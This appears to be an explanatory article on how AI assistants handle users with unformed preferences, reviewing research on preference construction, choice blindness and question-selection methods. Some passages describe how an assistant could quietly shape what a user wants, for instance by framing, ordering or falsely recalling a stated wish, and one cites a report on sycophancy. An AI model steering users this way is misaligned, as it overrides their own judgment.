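# How AI assistants should act when users have no settled preference

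## What it means for a user to have no settled preference

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks. People often know exactly what they want from it, such as a translation, a bug fix or a train time. They also bring it decisions they haven't made up their minds about, such as what to buy, how an essay should sound, or whether to move house. In those conversations, the assistant's questions, examples and suggestions help determine what the person ends up wanting. How the assistant should act in these conversations is a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Economists, psychologists and political scientists worked on versions of this problem long before AI assistants existed.

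A first-time hiker asks an assistant to find her a pair of boots and gives her size, her budget and a colour. She doesn't know that some boots run narrow and others wide, and she has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the rubber studs on the sole, which affects the ground she can safely walk on. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use this case in *Beyond expert users* to show that asking about lug depth doesn't help when the user doesn't know what the term means.

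A man is offered a better-paid job in a city four hours away. He knows the salary, has visited the city, and can name everything he would leave behind: his friends, his mother, and a flat he likes. He asks the assistant whether he should go.

### Settled, unstated and unformed preferences

A settled preference is a ranking of options that a person holds before the conversation and keeps when someone rewords the question or asks it again. The hiker's budget is settled because she gives the same limit of $150 whether someone asks if $200 is too much or asks what she is willing to spend.

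An unstated preference is one that the user has but has not told the assistant. Suppose the hiker avoids leather but did not think to mention it. The assistant can learn this by asking one question about materials, and her answer is true in the ordinary sense because she avoided leather before anyone asked. Many unstated preferences are also settled, and the assistant lacks only information that the user can supply.

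An unformed preference is one the person does not yet have, so a direct question about it has no true answer. The hiker has no view on lug depth. If the assistant asks whether she wants four millimetres or six, she may well pick one, because people often answer such questions by forming a preference on the spot, based partly on how the question was asked. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

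These states apply to particular features of a decision more than to whole people. In one request, the hiker has a settled preference about price, says nothing about leather, and has no preference about lug depth. It would therefore be a mistake to sort users into those who know what they want and those who don't, and treat everyone in a group alike.

The hiker lacks knowledge. Once she learns that deep lugs grip mud and shallow ones suit hard paths, her summer plans more or less determine her choice. The man with the job offer already has most of the facts, but he doesn't know how to weigh salary against friends, and learning more about the salary won't settle that. He says no when asked whether he wants to leave his friends, and also when asked whether he wants to turn down the best offer he has ever had.

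A man who can't decide whether to move to another city may face what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls a "preferential gap", where a person neither prefers one option to the other nor finds them equally good. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A gap differs from a tie in how the person responds to a small improvement in one option. If the two cities were exactly tied for the man, an extra hundred dollars a year in the new one would make him prefer to go, but if he faces a gap, he would still have no preference.

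A user with no settled preference between two jobs may still be quite sure that he wants to be a good son and to get on in his profession. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats preferences as layered, from momentary wants to practical goals, then commitments that belong to a person's identity, and finally broad values. Someone can be firm about his values and still be unable to rank the two jobs, because some of those values favor one job and some favor the other. An assistant can draw on those values to help him, but it cannot deduce the answer from them.

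An assistant can learn an unstated preference by asking about it, but asking doesn't work if the user hasn't formed the preference yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the draft's neutral tone, and asks for something more unusual. The assistant asks what kind of unusual tone, but the user doesn't know. The next draft is too intimate and the one after that is too distant. The user needs several more turns to work out that the essay should be personally revealing and emotionally restrained. The clarifying question fails because, as Kim and colleagues put it, "there is nothing to surface". The rejected drafts are more useful than the question because the user can react to them.

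Kim and colleagues assume in their model that users already have a general direction, which sharpens once the assistant shows them something relevant. The essay writer, for example, would always have disliked gushing prose but had not yet met any. Kim and colleagues concede that other users may begin with no direction, and that the assistant then has more influence over what those users come to want. The assistant is probably helping the hiker uncover a disposition, but it may be helping the man with the job offer create one, and the two can look the same from inside the conversation.

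An assistant can mistake an unformed preference for an unstated one, or the reverse. In the first case, it asks a question, the user improvises an answer, and the assistant treats that answer as a fact about the user for the rest of the conversation. The reverse error is less harmful but very irritating, as when the assistant explains boot soles to an experienced mountaineer, or explores life goals with someone who decided last week to quit and only wants help with the resignation letter.

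### What an assistant can do about it

Choice architecture is how options are presented to a person, including which ones are listed, their order, their wording, and whether one is preselected. Supermarket shelves, tax forms, and paragraphs of advice all have a choice architecture. One part of it is the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. An arrangement with no default, in which the person has to pick, is an active choice.

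A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will like and shows those first, as on video sites and in online shops. An assistant that searches a shop's catalogue does much the same job, but it can also ask the customer questions and explain product terms. Elicitation means finding out what someone prefers, by asking or by watching how they react. Decision support means giving someone information and structure to help them weigh the options, without picking one for them. Deferral means handing the decision back to the user, or putting it off until they know more. An assistant may also have a lean, which is an option it favours in what it says, openly or not.

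The assistant has six moves to choose from, and it can combine them:

| Move | With the hiker | With the man and his job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks where she plans to walk | Asks what he would miss most |
| Showing and explaining | Puts a deep-lugged boot beside a shallow one and says which ground suits each | Describes an ordinary week in each city |
| Setting a default | Fills in "medium width" on the order form, which stands unless she changes it | Schedules a polite refusal for Friday, which goes out unless he cancels it |
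| Recommending | Names one pair and gives its reasons | Tells him to take the job |
| Laying out the decision | Compares five pairs on grip, width, weight and price, with no winner | Sets out what he gains and loses either way, with no verdict |
| Handing back or waiting | Suggests trying on two pairs in a shop first | Suggests asking the employer for another week |

Some developers write rules for these moves into the assistant's instructions. The film-booking assistant in *MAESTRO* (2026) is told to act when the user's intent is clear. If a preference points to a best match that the user has not explicitly chosen, it suggests that option and waits for confirmation. If several options remain and nothing the user has said separates them, it asks. These rules seem sensible for booking films, because a person who has not mentioned a preference for evening showings can usually say whether they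 have one. But under the same rules, an assistant that sells boots would ask the hiker about lug depth even if the hiker had no preference about it.

Test designers make much the same assumption. Several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems, use conversations in which the user does not reveal everything at the start. According to *AcCoRD* (2026), most of them require the assistant only to draw out preferences that the user left unspecified and then satisfy them. An assistant can therefore score well without being tested on users who have no settled preference.

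### How developers train assistants, and what they take for granted

An assistant starts as a language model, a system trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers first train it on example answers until it reliably responds to requests. Human raters then compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any score that training pushes a model to raise is called a reward signal. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of a longer process, which now also includes training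 on problems where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether someone should change cities, so training for that kind of advice still relies heavily on human preferences.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The standard formula turns two of those numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. The formula has no separate way to represent a rater who cannot compare the two answers. That rater would come out near 50%, just like one who finds them equally good. Some rating forms do not even allow a tie. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert shows the eight-point scale that raters used for early Claude models, which has no midpoint and so forces them to favour one side. He also points out that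 preferences change during and after the rating and depend on how the comparison is framed, while the formula treats each judgment as a measurement of a fixed preference.

A second assumption is that the user already has a well-defined want. Kim and colleagues observe that RLHF rewards complete answers given in a single turn, as if the opening request contained every detail that mattered. Developers have also trained models to ask clarifying questions, which is an improvement, but that training still assumes the user has merely failed to express what they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that current methods of training on human preferences treat them as homogeneous and static.

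Companies do use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the company's written rules, along with whether users like the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has Claude criticise and revise its own responses against written principles during training. This makes raters less important, but written principles can also assume that the user wants something definite. In *Claude's Constitution*, for example, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals and unspoken background standards, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The same list includes respect for the user's autonomy and care for their long-term wellbeing, which still apply when the user has no idea what they want but don't determine which option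 the assistant should show first.

The usual approach is defensible for a lot of what people ask assistants to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise it, accept that people can generally trade one value against another in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, and that treating preferences as fixed is reasonable over short periods. This defence does not cover the man with the job offer, and requests like his are no longer unusual. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" to a degree it had not seen a year earlier. The defence does not quite cover the hiker either. Buying boots is as narrow a task as buying groceries, and she could easily weigh grip against price, but she does not know that grip is something to consider.

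### No move is neutral

An assistant cannot keep from influencing a user's preference as it forms. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral", and that eliciting a preference already affects how it forms. They distinguish what a system does from how it presents information, frames options and asks for input, and both can change what a person wants.

An assistant can easily shape the choice of a hiker who has no settled preference about boots. If it asks about width, she starts to care about width. If it doesn't mention lug depth, she chooses by colour, and leaving it out shapes her choice as much as a recommendation would have. If it shows her three pairs, it has to put one first, and the order can affect which she picks. The wording can too, since "aggressive" and "stiff on pavement" may both be accurate descriptions of the same sole.

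Even a scrupulous table of the man's decision depends on someone's choice of rows. Salary is a number and fits easily into a table, while an evening with old friends is harder to include. Telling him that only he can decide can also sway him, though it sounds even more neutral. If the employer wants an answer by Friday, an assistant that encourages him to take his time is helping him to decline.

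A remark about lug depth still differs from a hard sell in how far it moves the hiker, whether she can see what is happening, and whose interest it serves. But when a user has no settled preference, we lose the obvious way to check an assistant's work, which is to ask whether the user got what they wanted. Kanwal and Tran point out that this test cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets its way by shaping what they want. If one assistant talked the man into moving and another talked him into staying, and he came to be pleased with the choice in each case, both assistants would pass this test.

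## How preferences form while people are choosing

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded that people often form their preferences while answering a question about them, instead of reading them off a "master list". Economists had long assumed that people come to a decision with the options already ranked, which implies that the way they are asked shouldn't change the ranking. For example, a hiker who prefers deep-lugged boots to shallow-lugged ones should also be willing to pay more for them. Psychologists began testing this assumption in the late 1960s and found that different ways of asking often produce different rankings.

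### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. A long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both earn about $3.95 per play on average. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students which bet they would rather play in pairs like this one. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. Nearly three quarters of them (127) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

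Psychologists call it a preference reversal when a person ranks two options one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. Carelessness can't explain the pattern, because careless people would make mistakes in both directions, and 83% of the students never chose a long shot and then priced the safe bet above it. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price start from the dollar prize and adjust downwards for the odds, usually not far enough. This barely distorts the price of the safe bet, where the $4 is nearly certain, but it inflates the price of the long shot, where the prize is $16 and the bet loses two times in three. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. When another group named the most they would pay for each bet, they overpriced the long shots much less, and reversals were rarer but still occurred.

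Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested 14 students under conditions that encouraged careful answers. Each student sat alone with an experimenter, played for real money on a roulette wheel, and went through the bets three times, with only the last answers binding. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. In a transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student chose the safe bet three times in a row but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Someone could take points from him by selling him the long shot for 550, swapping it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. Of 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenter explained this series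 of trades, and two refused to change anything.

The effect has held up well. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it among customers of a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the safe bet in a typical pair priced the long shot higher. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments with the stated aim of discrediting the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but they still found the reversals. Reversals are less common when the prizes aren't money. Slovic reports a fall from 41% to 24% with prizes such as a restaurant dinner or a cinema pass, which makes sense if naming a price in dollars draws attention to dollar amounts.

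In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether these people simply wanted contradictory things by offering each person a sum of cash between the two prices he had named. The person's choices were circular in only 10% of the reversals. In the other 90%, the choices were consistent with one another and conflicted only with the prices. The experiment shows only that choosing and pricing can give different results, so it doesn't establish that the choices reveal the true preference and the prices are mistaken.

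Slovic describes a similar clash that doesn't involve gambling. Researchers asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. The researchers inferred from those numbers which programme each person would have chosen, and only 4% of the inferred choices favoured saving more lives. Saving more lives is a good reason to choose a programme, but filling in a number forces people to trade lives against money. The man with the job offer may likewise reach one answer if he asks himself whether friends matter more than his career, and another if he asks what salary would make up for leaving them.

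### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

When students reverse their preferences, the inconsistency shows that those preferences weren't settled. But people can also give consistent answers that depend on something arbitrary.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to go through with the purchase. Students with digits in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which of the two they wanted more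 even though they had little idea what either was worth to them.

A person's first valuation is partly arbitrary, and later valuations vary sensibly with quality or quantity while staying tied to the first. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

The first price people consider can keep affecting how much they ask for, even as they gain experience. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 132 people listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. Some were then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. Everyone then named a price for hearing 10, 30 and 60 seconds of it, three times each. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but those who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap did not close over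 the nine rounds. It also didn't close when people bid against each other in small auctions. Bids within each auction moved closer together, but they gathered around the price that the group had started from.

The first price people saw also influenced them more than the latest one. Ariely and colleagues played each participant three different noises and proposed a different price with each, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen 10, 50 and 90 cents. Those who had started at 90 cents still wanted an average of 63 cents to listen, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10.

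Suppose an assistant opens by asking the hiker whether she would pay $140 for really good grip. She says yes, and her next five answers about grip and price agree with the first. The assistant could easily mistake that agreement for a settled preference when she is only staying consistent with an answer she improvised. However, although the arbitrary number changed the price people put on the noise, it did not change where they ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus.

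Later work also suggests the effect is smaller than the keyboard figures imply. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation with ordinary goods and found only very weak effects, and none with lotteries. An arbitrary number can change a valuation, but it is unlikely to triple it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) make a more radical claim in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*. They report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

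### The order in which people question themselves

Query theory is one explanation of how people decide what something is worth. According to the theory, they ask themselves a series of questions and answer the early ones more fully. Once they have recalled several reasons for one side, reasons for the other become harder to remember.

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) developed the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* to explain the endowment effect. People who are given a coffee mug, for example, typically demand at least twice as much to give it up as other people will pay to get one. The usual explanation is that losing the mug hurts more than gaining it pleases. Johnson and colleagues proposed that owners first ask themselves why they should keep the mug and only then why they might want the money, while people without a mug think about the money first. Participants listed their thoughts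 as they decided, and the two groups' lists differed as the theory predicts. When participants had to consider the two questions in the opposite order, the price gap disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap between people who owned no mug.

The endowment effect is disputed. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, argue from their own experiments that people's reluctance to trade away a mug does not support the endowment effect or the idea that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. If they are right, query theory has less to explain. Their objection weakens the results on the order of questions less than the other results, because Johnson and colleagues could shift prices without giving anyone a mug.

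If query theory holds for larger decisions, the man with the job offer will reach a different view depending on whether he thinks first about what he would miss or what he would gain. An assistant that starts by asking "What would you miss most?" has chosen the order for him, even if it asks about the gains next.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at once and no more than 26% by the most generous count. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they had not made as confidently and in as much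 detail as their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

People can also miss a switch when they are choosing food or drink rather than photographs. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a supermarket tasting stall where researchers secretly switched the jams and teas that shoppers had picked. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

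People may also come to want the thing they have defended, which matters more for advice. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with 40 people, then had them choose again from the same pairs without any swaps. When there had been no swap the first time, participants picked the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they picked their original face only 57% of the time, and after a swap they had not noticed, only 44%. They also rated the rejected faces higher at the end of the session, when they saw each photograph alone.

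Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more, but in 2010 Chen and Risen found a flaw in the standard experiment. Participants rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises. Chen and Risen pointed out that this would happen even if tastes never changed and ratings were just imprecise, because the choice reveals what the person already liked, and the second rating will tend to agree with it. The card trick avoids this flaw. Participants with fixed tastes should have gone back to the face they originally picked, but many picked the other one. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled experiments that avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

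*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated the basic effect in a variety of domains. The word "blindness" may be wrong, though, because participants may notice the swap and keep quiet about it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), participants' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything. The researchers suspect that people notice at some level and hesitate to speak up. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

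Designers of assistants should worry about this on either interpretation. Suppose an assistant tells the hiker, "Since you wanted something light," when she never said that. She may not notice, or she may let it pass because the assistant seems competent. If she then explains why lightness matters to her, she may come to care about it.

### Strategies that save effort

*The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) offers an explanation for many of these findings. People choose among several decision strategies to suit the task, trading accuracy against mental effort. The most thorough strategy is to score every option on every feature, multiply each score by the feature's importance, and add up the results. Choosing the option that is best on the most important feature takes much less effort, and accepting the first option that is good enough on every feature sometimes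 takes even less.

Suppose someone has explained three features to the hiker, and she scores three boots out of ten:

| Boot | Fit (importance 5) | Grip (importance 3) | Lightness (importance 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 67 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |

With the same scores, she buys boot B if she adds everything up, boot A if she goes by fit alone, and boot C if she accepts any boot that scores at least five on every feature and the shop lists C first. Adding everything up takes nine multiplications and six additions, while going by fit only requires looking down one column, which helps explain why people switch to easier strategies when they are short of time or face many options. Accepting a default can take the least effort of all.

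The road-safety result fits this account. People asked to choose tend to go by the most important feature, while people asked for a missing number have to trade one feature against another. Slovic adds that people restructure a decision to make it easier, for example by ignoring small differences or by thinking up extra advantages for the option that is already ahead. Simon (2008) likewise describes people as often unsure of their preferences and liable to change them as they decide.

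An assistant changes how much effort this takes because it can do the sums instantly. But it needs to know how important each feature is, and someone with an unformed preference doesn't know that yet. If the hiker moves one point of importance from grip to fit, boot A beats boot B by 72 to 70. An assistant that chooses the weights without telling her has made much of the decision for her.

### Were the preferences there all along?

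Some researchers accept many of these experiments but still doubt that people form their preferences while choosing. Charles Plott, whose work with Grether failed to eliminate preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable tastes but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them, so the odd answers in laboratory experiments come from people who are new to the task.

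Some good evidence supports Plott. Slovic reports that two teams, Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994, finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The annoying-noise experiments are evidence against him, since people who had heard the noise and priced it nine times were no closer to agreement. Neither result is decisive. A few minutes of noise is not much experience, and nobody in those experiments was penalized for being inconsistent. But people who lose money whenever they contradict themselves may learn to be consistent without learning anything about what they like.

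A better test would start people from different questions or numbers, let them live with the results for a while, and then compare their rankings. If the rankings match, people probably discovered preferences they already had. If each group settles into its own consistent ranking, the starting point largely shaped it, and its consistency is weak evidence of what people wanted beforehand.

Itamar Simonson, who did some of the research on constructed preferences, argued in 2008 that the field had overstated how much preferences are constructed. He held that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions that lie dormant until they encounter the right thing. Someone might already be disposed to love a product that nobody has invented yet. He objected that researchers studying construction tend to test choices between closely matched options, where context is most likely to change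 the choice, and then generalise to all preferences. His view would gain support if researchers could use facts about people to predict how they will react to something new, and if their reactions stayed much the same however the researchers presented it.

The photograph experiment slightly supports Simonson's view. When participants had not noticed a swap, they still returned to their original face 44% of the time. If only their belief that they had chosen the other face mattered, that figure should have been close to 7%, the rate at which people changed their minds without a swap. The original preference had weakened but not vanished. The essay writer Kim and colleagues describe also fits Simonson's view.

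The three views probably describe different parts of the same decision. People seem fairly reliable at judging which of two similar things they like better and whether something they have tried is unpleasant. They are much less reliable at judging how much of one good thing they would give up for another, and the wording of a question and the order of their thoughts can influence these judgments most.

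### Where construction is strongest

Slovic expects people to construct preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or a home. The experiments suggest looking at three features of a decision: how well the person knows the domain, how much the options conflict, and whether the person has any experience of the outcome.

The hiker knows little about boots, and the first description of lug depth she hears could shape her opinion a good deal. But the trade-offs between features aren't very painful, and she can get experience easily. If the assistant has talked her into a narrow boot and she has wide feet, she will notice within ten minutes of trying it on in a shop. Lug depth is harder to judge because she can't test it on mud there, so she may rely on the assistant's explanation until she first hikes up a wet hill. Even then, she can buy different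 boots next time. Her situation is fairly close to the conditions under which Plott thinks people discover what they like.

The man with the job offer is in almost the opposite position. Little about the domain is new to him, but his goals conflict severely and have no common unit. He has never lived in the new city. He can't take the job repeatedly and compare the results, and if he goes, he will never learn how staying would have turned out. So practice and feedback will not remove the influence of whoever first framed the question for him. A year later he may defend his decision sincerely and in detail, as Johansson's participants defended choosing photographs they had not picked.

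## Asking the user questions

People readily answer questions about preferences they haven't formed, so an assistant that asks needs some way to tell whether the user already had a preference or formed one while answering.

### Signs that a preference is unformed

The most obvious sign of an unformed preference is that the user says "I don't know". People also say this when they don't care or want the conversation to end. A user with an unformed preference may well object to whatever the assistant picks, while one who doesn't care will accept it. Vague feedback is another sign. The essay writer who wanted a more unusual tone could tell that each draft was wrong but couldn't say how to fix it.

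Many questionnaires hide this uncertainty because they force people to choose. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) let people report it. They showed participants a lottery, such as a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, beside a list of guaranteed sums that rose from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. For each sum, participants marked whether they surely preferred the lottery, surely preferred the money, or were not sure. Someone might be sure they wanted the lottery up to £23, sure they wanted the money from £27, and unsure in between. Cubitt and colleagues analysed answers from 79 people, who between them valued 33 lotteries. On average, 87% of people marked an unsure range for a given lottery. For the lottery with prizes of £35 and £17, the range averaged £3.73.

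The pattern of participants' answers suggests that the ranges they marked reflected real uncertainty, although they earned nothing extra for reporting it accurately and might have marked a range just because the form had a column for it. The unsure range grew with the gap between the prizes and shrank when one outcome was nearly certain. When participants valued some of the lotteries a second time, the width of the range changed by only about 0.5 percent on average. People who marked wider ranges also tended to change their valuations more.

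An assistant could use the same method with the hiker. She may be sure she would pay $20 extra for a waterproof lining, sure she wouldn't pay $60, and unsure about the amounts in between. The assistant should record that range and not press her for a single number. Asking her again probably won't narrow the range much unless she learns something new about linings.

Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, examined whether this kind of uncertainty could explain preference reversals. Their model predicts both the usual reversal and its opposite. However, Cubitt and colleagues found little link between the ranges over which people were unsure and several other well-known inconsistencies in choices between lotteries, so such uncertainty doesn't explain inconsistent choices in general.

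The assistant can also repeat or reword a question to see whether the answer changes, but this test is less reliable than it looks. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries and repeated each pair several times. When other questions separated the repeats, 90% of students changed an answer at least once. When students answered the same question three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would, 71% still did.

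Nearly all the changes came on pairs where neither lottery was clearly better. In one such pair, one lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens, with equal chances, and the other paid 19, 32, 38 or 86. Hardly anyone changed their choice between a certain 85 tokens and a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of the students who had switched answers between consecutive repeats of a question said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge. The computer would pay out one randomly chosen round, so a student could spread the risk by picking each lottery some of the time. At least once, 29% of students paid a small fee to have a simulated coin decide for them. No one will hold the hiker to a randomly chosen answer, so if she reverses herself, she probably isn't hedging. She may have misread the question or learned something since, and the assistant can ask her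 what changed.

Consistent answers don't prove that a preference is settled either. The people who priced an annoying noise gave orderly answers for nine rounds while staying close to an arbitrary starting price.

### Choosing the next question

Suppose an assistant has decided that questions are worth asking. A standard statistical method for choosing them has five steps:

1. List the tastes the user might have and give each one a probability.
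2. For each possible question, work out how likely each answer is and how much uncertainty would remain after it.
3. Ask the question that removes the most uncertainty on average.
4. Raise the probability of the tastes that fit the answer and lower the others.
5. Repeat until the best remaining question would remove too little uncertainty to be worth the user's time.

The method measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If p(w) is the probability that the user has taste w, the entropy is:

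H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer a:

EIG(q) = H(W) − Σ p(a | q) H(W | a, q)

Once the user answers, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

p(w | a, q) = p(a | w, q) p(w) / p(a | q)

Suppose the assistant thinks the hiker would be happiest with one of four kinds of boot, which have deep or shallow lugs and a high or low ankle. If the four are equally likely, each has a probability of 25% and the entropy is 2 bits. The assistant asks whether she will walk in mud, which separates deep lugs from shallow ones. If she answers reliably, two kinds of boot remain at 50% each. The entropy falls to 1 bit, so her answer provides 1 bit of information.

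Now suppose that people give the wrong answer to this question 30% of the time, because some of them make an answer up. If she says yes, the probability rises to only 35% for each of the two deep-lugged boots and is still 15% for each of the two shallow-lugged ones. The entropy is about 1.88 bits, only 0.12 bits lower than before the question.

| Question | Wrong answers | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
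| Splits the four tastes in half | None | 1.00 bit |
| Singles out one taste of the four | None | 0.81 bits |
| Splits them in half | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Splits them in half | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| Splits them in half | 50% (pure guessing) | 0 bits |

A question the user can answer is far more useful than one that only divides the options neatly. Asking a hiker who is buying boots whether she wants four- or six-millimetre lugs divides the boots in the same way as asking whether she will walk through mud, but if she is guessing about the lugs, the assistant learns nothing from her answer.

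The method can account for unreliable answers only if the developer has a good estimate of p(a | w, q), the probability that a user with taste w gives answer a to question q. An assistant that assumes every answer is reliable will rule out half the boots even when the user was guessing.

A subtler mistake is to treat each answer as independent evidence. Suppose the assistant asks about grip in five different ways, assumes each answer is right 70% of the time, and gets five answers that agree. If the errors were independent, it could be nearly 99% sure that she wants deep lugs. But if she improvised the first answer and kept the other four consistent with it, the assistant should still be only 70% sure.

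When a user hasn't yet formed a preference, even treating her answers as 70% accurate is misleading, because she has no preference for them to match. The calculated entropy will fall as she answers, whether the assistant is discovering her preference or helping her form one.

### Language models that ask questions

Older systems mostly chose from a fixed set of questions, such as which of two products the user liked better, but a language model can write its own. Much of the recent work on this builds on *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023). Their method is called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In their experiments, GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. The model then predicted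 how each person would judge new cases, which the person also judged separately.

The experiments involved 388 participants. Some answered open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or questions about examples that the model had invented. Others wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted or, in the article task, labelled real articles. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs for articles and email addresses, and about equally good ones for the moral cases. They also led to better predictions than labelled articles did. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

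This is good evidence that questions help people express what they think, but weaker evidence that they thought it beforehand. If someone improvises a view on stealing bread during the interview and sticks to it for the next few minutes, the model's prediction will still be correct.

Li and colleagues looked for signs that the questions had changed people's minds. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering questions with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were generally close. But only 20 to 30 people used each method in each task, so a shift of ten percentage points on a single case would be hard to distinguish from chance. The questions could also have moved some people towards yes and others towards no, leaving the overall share about the same.

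In GATE, the language model judges which question would be informative. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the question by calculating expected information gain, and uses a language model to word it and interpret free-text replies. It keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much a user cares about each feature of an investment. It measures uncertainty about how the user would rank the available options, so it can ignore differences in taste that wouldn't change the ranking. It can ask the user to compare two options, say which of two features matters more, or confirm a firm rule. It can also propose features that nobody has mentioned.

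Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios, with 50 runs and 15 rounds of questions for each investor. They scored each recommendation by its regret, or how far it fell short of the best portfolio for that investor. After one round, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five rounds it was 0.038, more than 90% below either earlier system. More questions didn't always help. For two investors, GUIDE found a good portfolio quickly, but its recommendations fluctuated afterwards. Tiwari and colleagues think late questions that looked informative disturbed estimates that were already good.

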